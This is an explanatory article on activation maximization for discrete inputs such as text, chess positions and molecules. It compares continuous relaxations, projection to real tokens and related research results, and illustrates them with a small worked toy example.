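# Input-space explanations for discrete and structured inputs: text, game states and molecules

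## Activation maximization and the problem of discrete inputs

Activation maximization is a method in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what goes on inside trained artificial neural networks. A researcher picks one part of a network, holds the network's weights fixed, and constructs an input that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. The input is a kind of picture of what the part detects, so researchers also call the method feature visualization. Neuroscientists had the idea first. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat a series of images while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles.

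Activation maximization was developed on images, where changing every pixel slightly still produces an image. Text, chess positions and molecules consist of discrete parts from a fixed set, with nothing halfway between two words or two chess pieces. Most random combinations of these parts are gibberish, illegal or chemically impossible. Activation maximization therefore needs additional techniques for such inputs, and the choice of technique affects what the results mean.

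### What counts as a feature

Researchers call the part of the network under study a feature. The simplest kind is a neuron, a single unit whose activation is one number. Neurons are often hard to label. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows one in an image network that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. A layer of n neurons produces a vector h of n numbers, and any direction in that n-dimensional space can be a feature. Its activation is the dot product of h with the direction.

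A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. An encoder turns h into a much longer vector z, and a decoder rebuilds h from z. Training minimizes, on average over many activations, the quantity that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives as

‖h − decoder(z)‖² + α‖z‖₁, where z = encoder(h).

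The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, so minimizing the loss leaves nearly all of them at zero for any one input. Each entry of z is a latent. Latents tend to be easier to label than neurons, but they still vary a great deal. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) picked 205 latents from two families of open language models and sorted them by how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and how widely their activation spreads. Some respond to a single word, while others, such as a detector of French, stay active over a whole paragraph.

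Neurons, directions and latents come from the network, and the researcher has to find out what they detect. With a concept probe, the researcher chooses the concept first, collects inputs with and without it, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart using only the network's activations. Maximizing the classifier's output is called concept maximization. *Concept backpropagation* (2023) applied this method to a network for a six-by-six version of chess, among other cases.

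In every case, f(x) is the feature's activation on the input x and must be a single number. A language model computes an activation at every word, so text requires a convention for reducing these to one number. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025), a method for optimizing text, uses the activation at the last position.

### Climbing the gradient of an image

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name and its formula:

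x* = argmax f(x),

meaning that x* is the input for which f is largest. An image is a long list of pixel intensities, and f is differentiable in each of them. The same backpropagation that trains a network therefore gives the gradient ∇f(x), the direction in which a small change of the pixels raises the activation fastest. One starts from random pixels and repeats the step

x ← x + ε∇f(x),

where ε is a small step size. The procedure finds a local maximum, with no guarantee that a higher one doesn't exist elsewhere. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the dataset, since otherwise the activation could grow just by making the image brighter. They tried nine random starts per unit on networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs, and to their surprise most starts led to roughly the same pattern.

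Gradient ascent worked less well on larger networks. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), shows the result of starting from a random image and increasing a classifier's "bell pepper" output. The classifier labels the final image a bell pepper, but a person sees coloured noise. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the same difficulty for convolutional networks and for vision transformers, a newer design. So even where the gradient works perfectly, gradient ascent needs some way to keep the search near inputs that a person can recognize.

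### Searching a dataset instead

The obvious alternative to constructing an input is to search real ones. A researcher runs the network over a large collection of inputs, records the feature's activation on each, and keeps those with the highest activations, called the maximally activating examples. This is the standard practice for language models. Its advantages are that the examples are genuine text and that they are more varied, because the researcher can also look at weak and moderate activations, whereas optimization generally returns one extreme case.

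The amount of computation needed depends on how many features one wants to study. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, point out that thousands of features can share a single scan, while the computation for optimization grows in proportion to their number. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, give figures for a similar comparison. Their scan covers 36,864 passages of 128 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), or about 4.72 million token positions. Their own method places each token of the vocabulary in a short template and measures the response. It tests candidates instead of optimizing, but it also targets particular features. It needs about 0.59 million positions for one feature and 8.79 million for a hundred, nearly twice as many as the scan. For optimization itself, Cardoso and colleagues needed about 80 seconds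 per run on one graphics processor. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,000 latents would take about fifteen days.

Searching a dataset can only turn up inputs that are in it. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases like "for example" and "i.e.", and found by optimization that it also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple" and to redundant combinations like "ie for example". One would have to scan a lot of text to find these. Liu and colleagues examined a latent whose 45 available dataset examples mostly featured the English word "the". When they tested the whole vocabulary, 22 tokens activated the latent, none of which appeared in the examples. Many were forms of the Italian for "in the", such as "nel" and "nella", and there were related words in French, Arabic and other languages. Those tokens may well occur somewhere in the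 underlying corpus, but someone interpreting the latent from the available examples would not have seen them.

Features also occur together in real inputs. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a neuron, the cause could be the bird or the branch. In text, a topic may appear mostly in one language, so the examples don't show whether the latent tracks the topic or the language. Optimization adds only what raises the activation, so it tends to separate the causes from features that occur with them. Nguyen and colleagues optimized images until a captioning network produced the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches with no birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned one.

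These reasons for wanting optimized inputs apply to text at least as much as to images. Whether such inputs explain a feature well is a separate, empirical question.

### One-hot vectors and the illegal step

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens; Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 256,000. Each token can be written as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary item that is all zeros except for a 1 in the token's entry. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding matrix picks out the row that is the token's embedding, the list of numbers on which the rest of the network computes. Chess programs encode positions in a similar way. *Chess2vec* (Kapicioglu, 2020) describes a common encoding in which a position is an 8×8×12 block of zeros and ones. Each square has twelve entries, one for each kind of piece in each colour, and a 1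 marks the piece that stands there.

Looking up a token's embedding in a table is not a differentiable operation, but multiplying its one-hot vector by the embedding matrix is, and it gives the same embedding. So we can still compute how f would change if any entry of the one-hot vector grew slightly. But a step along this gradient can produce a vector that corresponds to no text. For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the current input is the second, represented by (0, 1, 0). If the gradient is (0.4, −0.2, 0.9) and the step size is 0.1, the new vector is (0.04, 0.98, 0.09). The network can still compute an activation from this vector, but it doesn't represent any token. Taking the step in embedding space doesn't help, because token embeddings are isolated points and almost every small step from one ends at a point that isn't a token embedding.

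Digital images are discrete too, with 256 levels per colour channel, but rounding a pixel to the nearest level moves it by half a level at most, which is usually harmless. The token nearest to a given vector may be far away and mean something else. Allowing invalid values doesn't solve this problem for text. Erhan and colleagues got better pictures of digits when they let pixel values run outside the permitted range than when they enforced it. A person can still look at an image with a few impossible intensities, but can't read a word that is 98 percent one token and 9 percent another.

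Trying every possible input is feasible only for very short inputs. Liu and colleagues do it for one free position, but ten positions would allow about 10⁵⁴ sequences with Gemma's vocabulary.

### Valid inputs and typical inputs

A constructed input can be invalid, meaning that it breaks the hard rules of its domain, or valid but not typical, meaning that it obeys those rules but is unlike anything the network would ever receive.

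For text, the first test is easy to pass, since any sequence of real tokens is valid, but typicality is hard to achieve. One task in the benchmark by Graham and colleagues was to rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that a model would predict that experts found the plan "rash" rather than "sound". An optimizer produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Every token is real, but nobody would write this sentence. It works because words like "shingles" and "fever" steer the model towards "rash" in the sense of a skin condition.

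In chess, it is hard to check whether an input is valid. A position is legal if some sequence of legal moves leads to it from the starting position. Some illegal positions are easy to recognise, such as those with two kings on neighbouring squares or a pawn on the first rank, but *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams* (2021) states that nobody can list all the illegal cases and that proving a position illegal is usually hard. A position with nine white queens can be legal, since all eight pawns may promote, but it is very unlike the games from which a chess network learns.

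Chemists often write molecules as strings in a notation called SMILES, in which letters stand for atoms and "=" for a double bond. The string CO=C, an example from *Recent advances in the Self-Referencing Embedding Strings (SELFIES) library* (2023), is well formed but gives the oxygen atom three bonds, where a stable one has two. Small edits often make a string invalid. In a test from *Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)* (2019) that started from the SMILES string of the drug MDMA, only 9.9% of strings were still valid after one random change, and 1.1% after three. A molecule can also satisfy every bonding rule but be one that chemists can't readily make. In *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, Gao and Coley (2020) found that leading molecule generators propose such structures on several tasks.

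Many papers describe the goal as staying on a "manifold". Thompson and colleagues, for example, call fluent language "a small manifold in prompt space". The term is apt in that good inputs are a tiny part of a huge space, but it is loose. In mathematics, a manifold of one or more dimensions looks like ordinary continuous space close up, so one can move along it continuously. Sentences are separate points with no continuous path between them, so the term obscures the difficulty that sets text apart from images.

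### The objective, and four ways to pursue it

The distinction between valid and typical goes straight into the mathematics. The general problem is to

maximize f(x) + λ log p(x) over all valid x.

Here p(x) is the probability of x under a model of the data, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of typicality relative to activation. The objective treats validity as a constraint and includes typicality as a term in the score. Setting λ = 0 gives plain activation maximization. If p is uniform over a dataset and zero elsewhere, the problem becomes a search for maximally activating dataset examples. Most practical methods fall between these two cases.

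Nguyen and colleagues derive this form for images from probability theory. Let y be the event that the network assigns the chosen class. Then p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x), and its logarithm is log p(y|x) + log p(x), which is the objective with log p(y|x) as the feature and λ = 1. Older techniques also fit this form, such as shrinking an image's pixel values slightly at each step. This amounts to assuming a bell-curve prior centred on zero, because the logarithm of that curve is a constant minus a multiple of ‖x‖². For text, p(x) can come from a language model, and Thompson and colleagues use the average log-probability per token. When f is a raw activation, λ has no natural value, because activations and log-probabilities are in different units. A strong prior also makes it unclear whether a detail in the result came from the network under study or from the prior.

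Researchers use four broad approaches when x is discrete. Continuous relaxation replaces each choice of token or piece with a weighted mixture of the options so that gradients apply. Projection optimizes a vector without requiring it to be valid, then replaces it with the nearest real token or valid object, either at intervals or at the end. Discrete search considers only valid inputs, changing one part at a time and keeping the changes that score best. Generative priors use a model of the data distribution p(x) to steer the search toward typical inputs. Many working methods combine two or more of these approaches.

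### A toy example

The first three approaches can fail in ways that a very small case makes visible. Suppose an input has one position and the vocabulary has three tokens, with two-dimensional embeddings:

| Token | Embedding | f |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 |
| C | (−1, −1) | 1 |

The feature is f(e) = e₁e₂, the product of the two coordinates. It is positive when they have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, which makes it a simple stand-in for the interactions that real networks compute. The three tokens are equally probable, so the prior does not affect the answer. Checking all three shows that the right answer is C.

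Gradient ascent from A begins in the direction (0, 1), since the gradient at a point (e₁, e₂) is (e₂, e₁). A step of size 0.1 leads to (1, 0.1), which scores 0.1. This is higher than the score of either A or B, but the point is not the embedding of any token. Further steps climb toward (1, 1), which scores 1, then (2, 2), which scores 4, and so on without limit, while C lies on the other side of the origin.

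## Relaxing discrete choices into continuous ones

Gradient ascent on an embedding fails in the toy example because nothing ties the vector to the vocabulary. A relaxation does this by optimizing weights on the tokens instead. If the rows of a matrix X are the one-hot vectors of a text and M is the embedding matrix, the feature's activation is f(XM). In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried three ways of optimizing X, each meant to fix a fault in the previous one.

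### From free weights to a softmax

The simplest way is to let the entries of X take any value and climb the gradient. The entries can then become very large or negative, unlike those of the one-hot vectors that the network was trained on. In the toy example, weights (a, b, c) on the tokens A, B and C give the embedding (a − c, b − c), which scores (a − c)(b − c). At A, where the weights are (1, 0, 0), the gradient is (0, 1, −1), so a step of size 0.1 leads to (1, 0.1, −0.1) and raises the score to 0.22. With further steps, the score and the weights on A and B grow without limit, while the weight on C, the right answer, stays negative.

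A softmax rules out such weights. Each position now has a list of free scores x, called logits, and the weights are

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The token weights are always positive and add up to 1, so the network receives a weighted average of real token embeddings. *Generating and designing DNA with deep generative models* (2017) applied activation maximization to DNA with a similar relaxation, using a probability distribution over the four bases at each position.

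But the best average may be far from any single token. Suppose the toy search starts on the A–B side, with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The embedding is (0.7, 0), which scores 0, and the gradient raises the weight of B and lowers that of C. The search settles at an equal blend of A and B, with embedding (0.5, 0.5) and score 0.25, where no small change to the weights raises the score. Rounding the blend to a single token gives whichever of A and B has the slightly larger weight, and both score 0. The activation lost by rounding, here 0.25, is the rounding gap. C would have scored 1, but the path to it passes through the even mixture of all three tokens, which scores 0.

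The result depends heavily on the starting point. Any start that gives C the largest weight leads to C, so a few random restarts would solve this example. They may not be enough with hundreds of thousands of tokens and several positions.

### Noise and a falling temperature

A blend would do no harm if the search were forced to give it up gradually. This is the idea of the Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced for training networks that make discrete choices internally. It changes the weights p into

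qᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

Each gᵢ is random noise, computed as −log(−log u) from a number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, the token with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ is a random draw from the distribution p. A token with weight 0.1 is therefore chosen in one draw out of ten on average.

The temperature τ controls how strongly q concentrates on its largest entry. Without the noise, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 stay the same at τ = 1. The largest becomes 0.66 at τ = 0.5 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1, where the network's input is very close to a real token. At low temperatures, however, the gradients vary wildly from one draw to the next. Jang and colleagues start at a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero, which they call annealing.

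They found that a variety of temperature schedules worked well. But in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), which uses the technique to help train a network to write programs, lowering the temperature too quickly severely degraded performance.

With the noise, the search in the toy example can reach C. From the starting weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, C gets the largest weight in about one draw in ten, and the gradient near C raises its weight. The other nine draws mostly lower it, though, and as it falls, C comes out largest less often. Annealing guarantees that the search ends close to a token, but that token may be a poor choice.

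### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator computes the score without blends. It feeds the network a real one-hot vector, usually the token with the largest weight. Picking the largest weight has no useful gradient, since a small change in the logits usually leaves the same token with the largest weight. The backward pass therefore treats the one-hot vector as if it were the softmax weights p, and sends the gradient through them to the logits. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the method in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* and described it as a heuristic. Jang and colleagues combined it with their own method, using a discrete draw in the forward pass and the Gumbel-softmax gradient in the backward pass.

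There is no rounding gap, because every score belongs to a real token. The gradient can still be wrong, for a reason that Wang and Bui (2026) set out in *Beyond ReinMax*. Ideally one would follow the gradient of the expected score when tokens are drawn from p, which is

Σᵢ f(token i) ∇pᵢ.

In the toy example the expected score is simply the weight of C, so this gradient leads to C from any start. But each step requires evaluating f on every token of the vocabulary, even for a single position. The straight-through estimator needs one evaluation. On average it amounts to replacing the true difference between two tokens with a straight-line extrapolation from one of them:

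f(i) − f(j) ≈ ∇f(j) · (i − j).

From A, this predicts that switching to B will raise the score by 1 and switching to C will lower it by 1. Switching to B actually leaves the score unchanged, and switching to C raises it by 1. A search that follows these predictions moves weight to B until B has the most weight. The roles of A and B then swap, and the search moves weight back to A. It keeps alternating between A and B, which both score 0, while the weight of C shrinks.

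A refinement called ReinMax in effect averages the gradients at both tokens before extrapolating. This gives exactly the right differences for the toy feature because it is quadratic, but real networks are not. ReinMax's estimates are also noisier. In one of Wang and Bui's tests, their standard deviation was 7.4, compared with 2.7 for straight-through, though those tests involved training autoencoders with discrete latents, not activation maximization.

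Protein designers now combine several of these techniques in a single run. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acids. *TorchCraft* (2026) optimizes this chain by following gradients through a frozen network that predicts its structure. The schedule can start with soft probabilities, lower the temperature and finish with straight-through steps on one-hot sequences. *SwitchCraft* (2026) runs 240 steps in four stages and feeds its predictor a weighted mixture of the raw logits, the softmax weights and the straight-through version. Both maximize design goals computed from the predicted structure, not hidden features. Related techniques for other inputs include binary masks for chess positions and one-hot vectors with added noise, which PASITHEA uses for molecules.

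### Neurons in a caption model

Poerner and colleagues tested the relaxations on Imaginet, a model with two recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word and share word embeddings. One network predicts the next word, and the other, the visual model, predicts features of the image the sentence describes. Both learned from 566,435 image captions. The researchers picked 160 neurons at random from the projection layer, where the networks produce their outputs, and built a five-word input for each neuron.

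They compared five methods. Corpus search took the most activating five-word sequence from real text. Embedding optimization followed the gradient upward in embedding space and then took the nearest real words. The other three methods optimized X, each using one of free weights, a softmax or an annealed Gumbel-softmax, and kept the highest-scoring word at each position. They repeated the comparison in the recurrent hidden layer using groups of neurons that tend to fire together, because a single neuron there reaches its maximum too easily to be a useful test.

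Embedding optimization, free weights and the plain softmax were not competitive. The optimized embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 would mean the same direction. The Gumbel-softmax, however, beat corpus search in both layers of both networks. Paired t-tests, which check whether a difference is consistent across neurons, gave values between −14.1 and −33.6, all with p < 0.001. In the seven examples that the paper prints, the gain in activation ranges from 16 to 43 percent. Four of them are:

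| Neuron | Corpus search | Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Visual model, no. 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers (48.44) | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas (64.46) |
| Next word "race" | finish line at a horse (9.45) | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they (13.32) |
| Next word "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an (13.28) | campbell lawn raincoat under an (17.54) |
| Next word "left" | a giraffe looks to its (10.64) | fest stares stares to their (13.22) |

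(The misspellings come from the model's dictionary.)

The "race" neuron outputs the score for "race" as the next word. Corpus search suggests that it responds to horse racing, while the optimized input also contains a word for motorcycles. But this compares one optimized input with one caption fragment, and a longer list of top fragments might also have included motorcycles.

The optimized inputs for the visual model rarely contain function words like "a" and "and", which suggests that the model doesn't use them and that they appear in the corpus examples only because they are common in real captions. The optimized inputs for the next-word network, however, keep "under an" just before "umbrella" and "to their" just before "left". Poerner and colleagues conclude that this network has learned some syntax. Corpus search couldn't have shown this difference between the networks, because all its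 examples are grammatical.

The paper measures success by activation alone, assuming that a higher activation means a better representation. None of the optimized sequences is a phrase anyone would write, and the paper doesn't test whether reading them helps people understand the neurons.

### The attempt on BERT

*What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) applied the same approach to BERT, a much more complex language model. It started the optimization from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most. The optimizer could keep that sentence or improve on it, so it should have done at least as well as corpus search.

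It often did worse, finding strongly activating sentences for only some neurons. Changing one word succeeded more often than changing a whole sentence, but not always. When the optimizer could also alter the special markers that open and close BERT's input, it failed completely. In one successful run, the activation rose about 31 percent, from 0.0436 to 0.0570, and the sentence quickly turned into gibberish. During that run, the activation of the blend and the activation of the top-ranked tokens converged as the temperature fell, so annealing did close the rounding gap. The remaining problem was that the search often ended at a poor solution.

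Bäuerle and Wexler looked for the cause by optimizing a single word and testing every word in the vocabulary at that position. In one case the best choice was "hands", but it had a very low weight during annealing and the search never returned to it. The search ended up choosing between the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly. A token can contribute little to a blend and still be the best on its own, as C is in the toy example. The formula in their article divides the token scores by the temperature and applies a softmax, with no noise term. If the experiments also ran without noise, there were no random draws that could have raised the weight of a token that had fallen behind.

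They found a second problem when looking at a neuron that responded strongly to "for". None of the words closest to "for" in embedding space was among the thirty that activated the neuron most. A gradient can lead to a token only if the activation starts to rise some distance away from it, and here the activation apparently rose little before reaching "for".

The same optimizer did better at reconstructing a sentence from a layer's activations. Bäuerle and Wexler recorded the whole layer's activations for one sentence, started from a random sentence of the same length, and minimized the difference between the two sets of activations. They recovered much of the original sentence, most completely from the early layers. In some layers, the reconstruction replaced "duties" and "sites" with "interests" and "venues". So the code worked, and relaxation can handle a model like BERT when the target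 is informative enough. A layer gives the optimizer hundreds of numbers to match at every position, rather than a single neuron's one number, which may barely change until the right word appears.

### Optimizing a label instead of an input

Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, used a softmax relaxation to find a word that describes a feature, rather than a text that activates it. Their method puts a candidate label into a question to a language model, Llama 3 8B: is this word, in this text, an example of this concept? A good label is one for which the model's answers match the words on which the feature is active. The label is a softmax blend of the whole vocabulary, and gradient descent minimizes

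L = L_acc + λ_ent · (−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) + λ_kl · Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

L_acc measures how badly the answers predict the feature's activations. The next term is the entropy of the weights, which is zero for a single token and grows as the weights spread out, so it penalizes blends directly. The last term favours natural labels by using q, the model's own prediction of what would appear at that place in the question.

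The label for a feature that is active on animals converged to "animal" after about 500 steps, with "rabbit" briefly prominent before that. The label for a feature active on numbers became "number". For a feature active on Chinese text, the search seemed stuck in an uninformative blend until step 280, when it jumped to "中文", the Chinese word for the language, although the question was in English. At ten test words per step, finding "animal" took about 5,000 evaluations, compared with the roughly 128,000 needed to try every Llama 3 token on just one test word.

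Two attempts failed. A feature for mammals got the label "animal" when the training text contained few other animals, because the broader label was then almost as accurate. With a balanced word list, the method found "mamm". A feature for palindromes got the label "a", because Llama couldn't recognize palindromes even when given the correct label.

All these features were synthetic. Schulz and Fallows chose which words each one was active on and tuned the settings case by case. The method has not yet labeled a real latent. It also produces only one token, which is restrictive even for a simple concept, as "mamm" shows. To produce a description such as "the word 'left' when it means a direction", it would have to optimize several positions together, which Schulz and Fallows propose as a next step.

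An entropy penalty doesn't remove the underlying difficulty either. In the toy example, any entropy weight above 0.5 makes the equal blend unstable and moves it toward A or B, each of which is a real token but scores 0.

### Keeping discarded tokens in play

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) deal more directly with the loss of tokens like "hands". They try to recover a text from the next-word scores that a language model computes for it. Their optimizer, SODA, uses a softmax at a fixed low temperature of 0.05. After every step it multiplies all logits by 0.9, which pulls the weights back toward an even spread, so a token that lost out early can return. Every 50 steps it clears the record of past gradients used to smooth its updates, and every 1,500 steps it restarts from random logits. It also rounds the blend at each step and stops if the rounded text already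 reproduces the scores, so the blend doesn't have to become sharp.

In a test on a small model, SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs that were one to ten tokens long. Gradient descent on embeddings recovered 24.6%, a method that projects onto the nearest real tokens recovered 14.1%, and a discrete search recovered 11.8%. The softmax alone accounts for little of this improvement. With all its other changes removed, SODA recovered 23.4%, no better than gradient descent on embeddings. Removing only the decay of the logits cut the recovery rate to 20.0%, and removing only the resets cut it to 44.2%.

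The advantage shrinks as the search space grows. SODA recovered every input of up to three tokens, 66.0% of eight-token inputs and 13.6% of ten-token inputs. Vocabulary size mattered more than model size. At six tokens, SODA recovered 71.4% of inputs to a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, but only 35.2% for a Qwen model with a third as many parameters and a vocabulary of about 152,000. This may partly explain why relaxations work better for protein designers, who choose among 20 amino acids, than they did for Bäuerle and Wexler.

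Recovering a text is also easier than maximizing a feature, for the same reason that reconstruction worked on BERT. The target consists of tens of thousands of scores, and the error drops to zero when the optimizer finds the answer. A feature gives only one number, with no value that marks success. Sparse latents are even harder to maximize because they are exactly zero on most inputs and so provide no gradient there, unless one optimizes the value before the cutoff. Cardoso and colleagues note that some latents respond to a single token in the vocabulary, which is very hard to find.

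Thompson and colleagues cited the failure on BERT as a reason to search over real tokens instead, and most later work on language-model features has done the same. All four methods that Cardoso and colleagues compared on latents of Gemma 2 2B add or replace whole tokens. Apart from the stopping rule, SODA's safeguards would need few changes to work with a feature objective. A comparison on the same latents would therefore show whether relaxation failed on BERT because of the blends or because of how researchers annealed them.

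## Projecting optimized vectors back to real tokens

A relaxation uses the vocabulary to constrain the search at every step. The simplest form of projection removes that constraint and looks up the nearest real token only at the end. The unconstrained ascent produces very large activations, but most of the information is lost in the lookup.

### The two-step recipe

The first step is ordinary gradient ascent on a vector e in embedding space. The second step replaces e with the token whose embedding eᵢ is most similar to it, usually by cosine similarity,

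cos(e, eᵢ) = e · eᵢ / (‖e‖ ‖eᵢ‖),

which compares directions and ignores lengths. Some researchers use the Euclidean distance ‖e − eᵢ‖ or the plain dot product instead. If the text has several tokens, the lookup treats each position separately. (One can also project onto fluent text as a whole, as inpainting does by having a language model rewrite parts of an optimized text.)

In the toy example, the unlimited ascent from A reaches (3.42, 3.30) after twenty steps of size 0.1, where it scores 11.3. This vector's cosine similarity is 0.72 to A, 0.69 to B and −1.00 to C, so the recipe returns A, which scores 0. A search from B returns B, which also scores 0. Limiting the vector's length doesn't help, because on a circle of radius 1 the search stops at (0.71, 0.71), still between A and B and directly opposite C. Only starting points whose coordinates have a negative sum lead to C.

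### Projecting at every step

Projecting after each step ensures that the optimizer computes every gradient at a real token, but the search can then get stuck. In the toy example, a step from A leads to (1, 0.1), where the nearest token is still A, so the search never leaves A unless the step size exceeds 1. In that case, it jumps to B and then back to A.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid the stalling by keeping a continuous copy of the vector. Their algorithm, PEZ, repeats

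e′ = nearest token embedding to e,
e ← e + γ∇f(e′),

where γ is the step size. The gradient comes from the real token e′, but the update goes to the continuous copy e, so small steps in the same direction add up until the nearest token changes. They took the idea from the training of networks whose weights can only be, say, −1 or 1. It is the straight-through estimator again, applied to embeddings instead of logits. It also fails on the toy example in the same way: after eleven steps from A the copy reaches (1, 1.1), the projection switches to B, and the search goes on alternating between the two.

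Wen and colleagues optimized prompts for tasks rather than inputs for hidden features. In one task, GPT-2 Large classified film reviews as positive or negative. A fixed template alone gave 80.8% accuracy. Adding ten tokens found by PEZ raised this to 88.1%, and plain projection at every step reached 87.6%, so the continuous copy made little difference here. A soft prompt, which is a sequence of free vectors placed before the text and never projected, reached 93.4%. Restricting the prompt to real tokens therefore lost about five of the 12.6 points that the soft prompt gained over the template. On a second task, sorting news by topic, PEZ beat plain projection by about two points.

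In another experiment, they searched for eight tokens that CLIP, a network that matches texts to images, would rate as similar to a given picture. For one picture, the search returned "milkyway" and "campfire", the picture's two main elements, along with tokens that aren't words. These results can help identify what is in the picture, but someone still has to decide which tokens to take seriously.

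PEZ has done worse elsewhere. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried it on yes-or-no reading questions with a small model and got 38% accuracy, the same as with no prompt, against 62% for soft prompts. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model always answered "no" in one case and "yes" in the other, so the result may be weak evidence about either method. PEZ failed more clearly in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, where Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) tried to recover texts from a language model's hidden states. PEZ recovered none of them, while their own method, which tests real tokens at one position after another, recovered all of them. An exact answer existed every time, so PEZ failed because of its search. However, their method could confirm each token before moving on to the next, which feature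 maximization cannot do.

### Free vectors and real words in BERT

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) applied the two-step recipe to 924 neurons, sampling 77 from each of BERT's twelve layers. For each neuron, they optimized a single input position between BERT's two special markers, without regularization. The optimizer could put any weights on the 30,522 vocabulary items, which in effect let it reach any point in the 768-dimensional embedding space. Since the input was a single position, they could also try every word in the vocabulary to find the one that activated each neuron most.

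The free vectors produced a mean activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real words. Length explains little of this gap, because the optimized vectors were only 1.29 times as long as the word embeddings. But their directions were far from those of real words. The mean cosine similarity between an optimized vector and the closest word was 0.124, even lower than the 0.24 that Poerner and colleagues found in their much smaller model. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch", 0.33 to "pillows" and 0.15 to "unit", and its similarity to about half of the vocabulary is between 0.1 and 0.2. For one neuron in the first layer, the three closest words were "fuscous", "sicilian" and "snails".

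The strongest evidence against the recipe is that for 99.7% of the 924 neurons, the word closest to the optimized vector was not the word that activated the neuron most. Projection therefore found the best word for about three of them.

They then asked how many neurons it takes to get a word back. For each of 100 words they picked the k neurons that the word activated most, relative to the highest activation that any word gave each neuron, and optimized a vector for the average activation of the group:

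| Neurons in the group | Original word is the closest | Mean cosine to the original word | Activation of free vector ÷ activation of word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.008 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 48% | 0.085 | 2.8 |
| 250 | 67% | 0.207 | 1.9 |
| 450 | 65% | 0.266 | 1.7 |

At 250 neurons, the closest words to the vector for "hilltop" were "hilltop", "rooftop", "horizon" and the seemingly unrelated "buckingham". Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons. The table shows how many neurons one has to specify before free ascent ends near a particular word, but not whether BERT stores the word in those neurons. The researchers chose each group by looking at what the word activates, which they admit may seem circular, and a larger group is a more informative target, as whole layers were for Bäuerle and Wexler.

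### Does activation outside the vocabulary matter?

Baeumel and colleagues argue that explanations of single neurons in terms of words are unfaithful. Activation maximization assumes that the input which activates a neuron most shows what the neuron encodes, but the best word reaches only about 3% of the activation that a free vector can produce. They conclude that a word misses nearly everything the neuron responds to. On this view, methods like the Gumbel-softmax give unfaithful explanations because they force the search to end at real words.

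But BERT never receives those vectors when it reads text. If a faithful explanation is one that matches what a feature responds to and does in the model, then responses to inputs that never occur shouldn't count against it. In the toy example, "responds to C" completely and correctly describes the feature on the three inputs that exist. Yet C reaches 9% of the free vector's score after twenty steps and about 1% after thirty. A longer search can make the percentage as small as one likes, even though the feature's behaviour on tokens stays the same.

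The activations of BERT's neurons converged, unlike the toy feature's, so the 3% is at least a stable number. But it is still a ratio between the response to a word, which BERT receives in normal use, and the response to a vector that it doesn't. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that their vectors may be adversarial inputs from an uninterpretable part of the space, like the noise images that unregularized ascent finds in image networks. The comparison also puts real text at a disadvantage because it uses a single word with no context. BERT normally processes sentences, and a neuron might respond much more strongly to some phrase than to any isolated word.

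Word-based explanations of neurons may still be wrong for other reasons, for instance because a neuron responds to several unrelated things. One can test an explanation by checking whether the word predicts when the neuron fires on real text, which the 3% figure doesn't measure.

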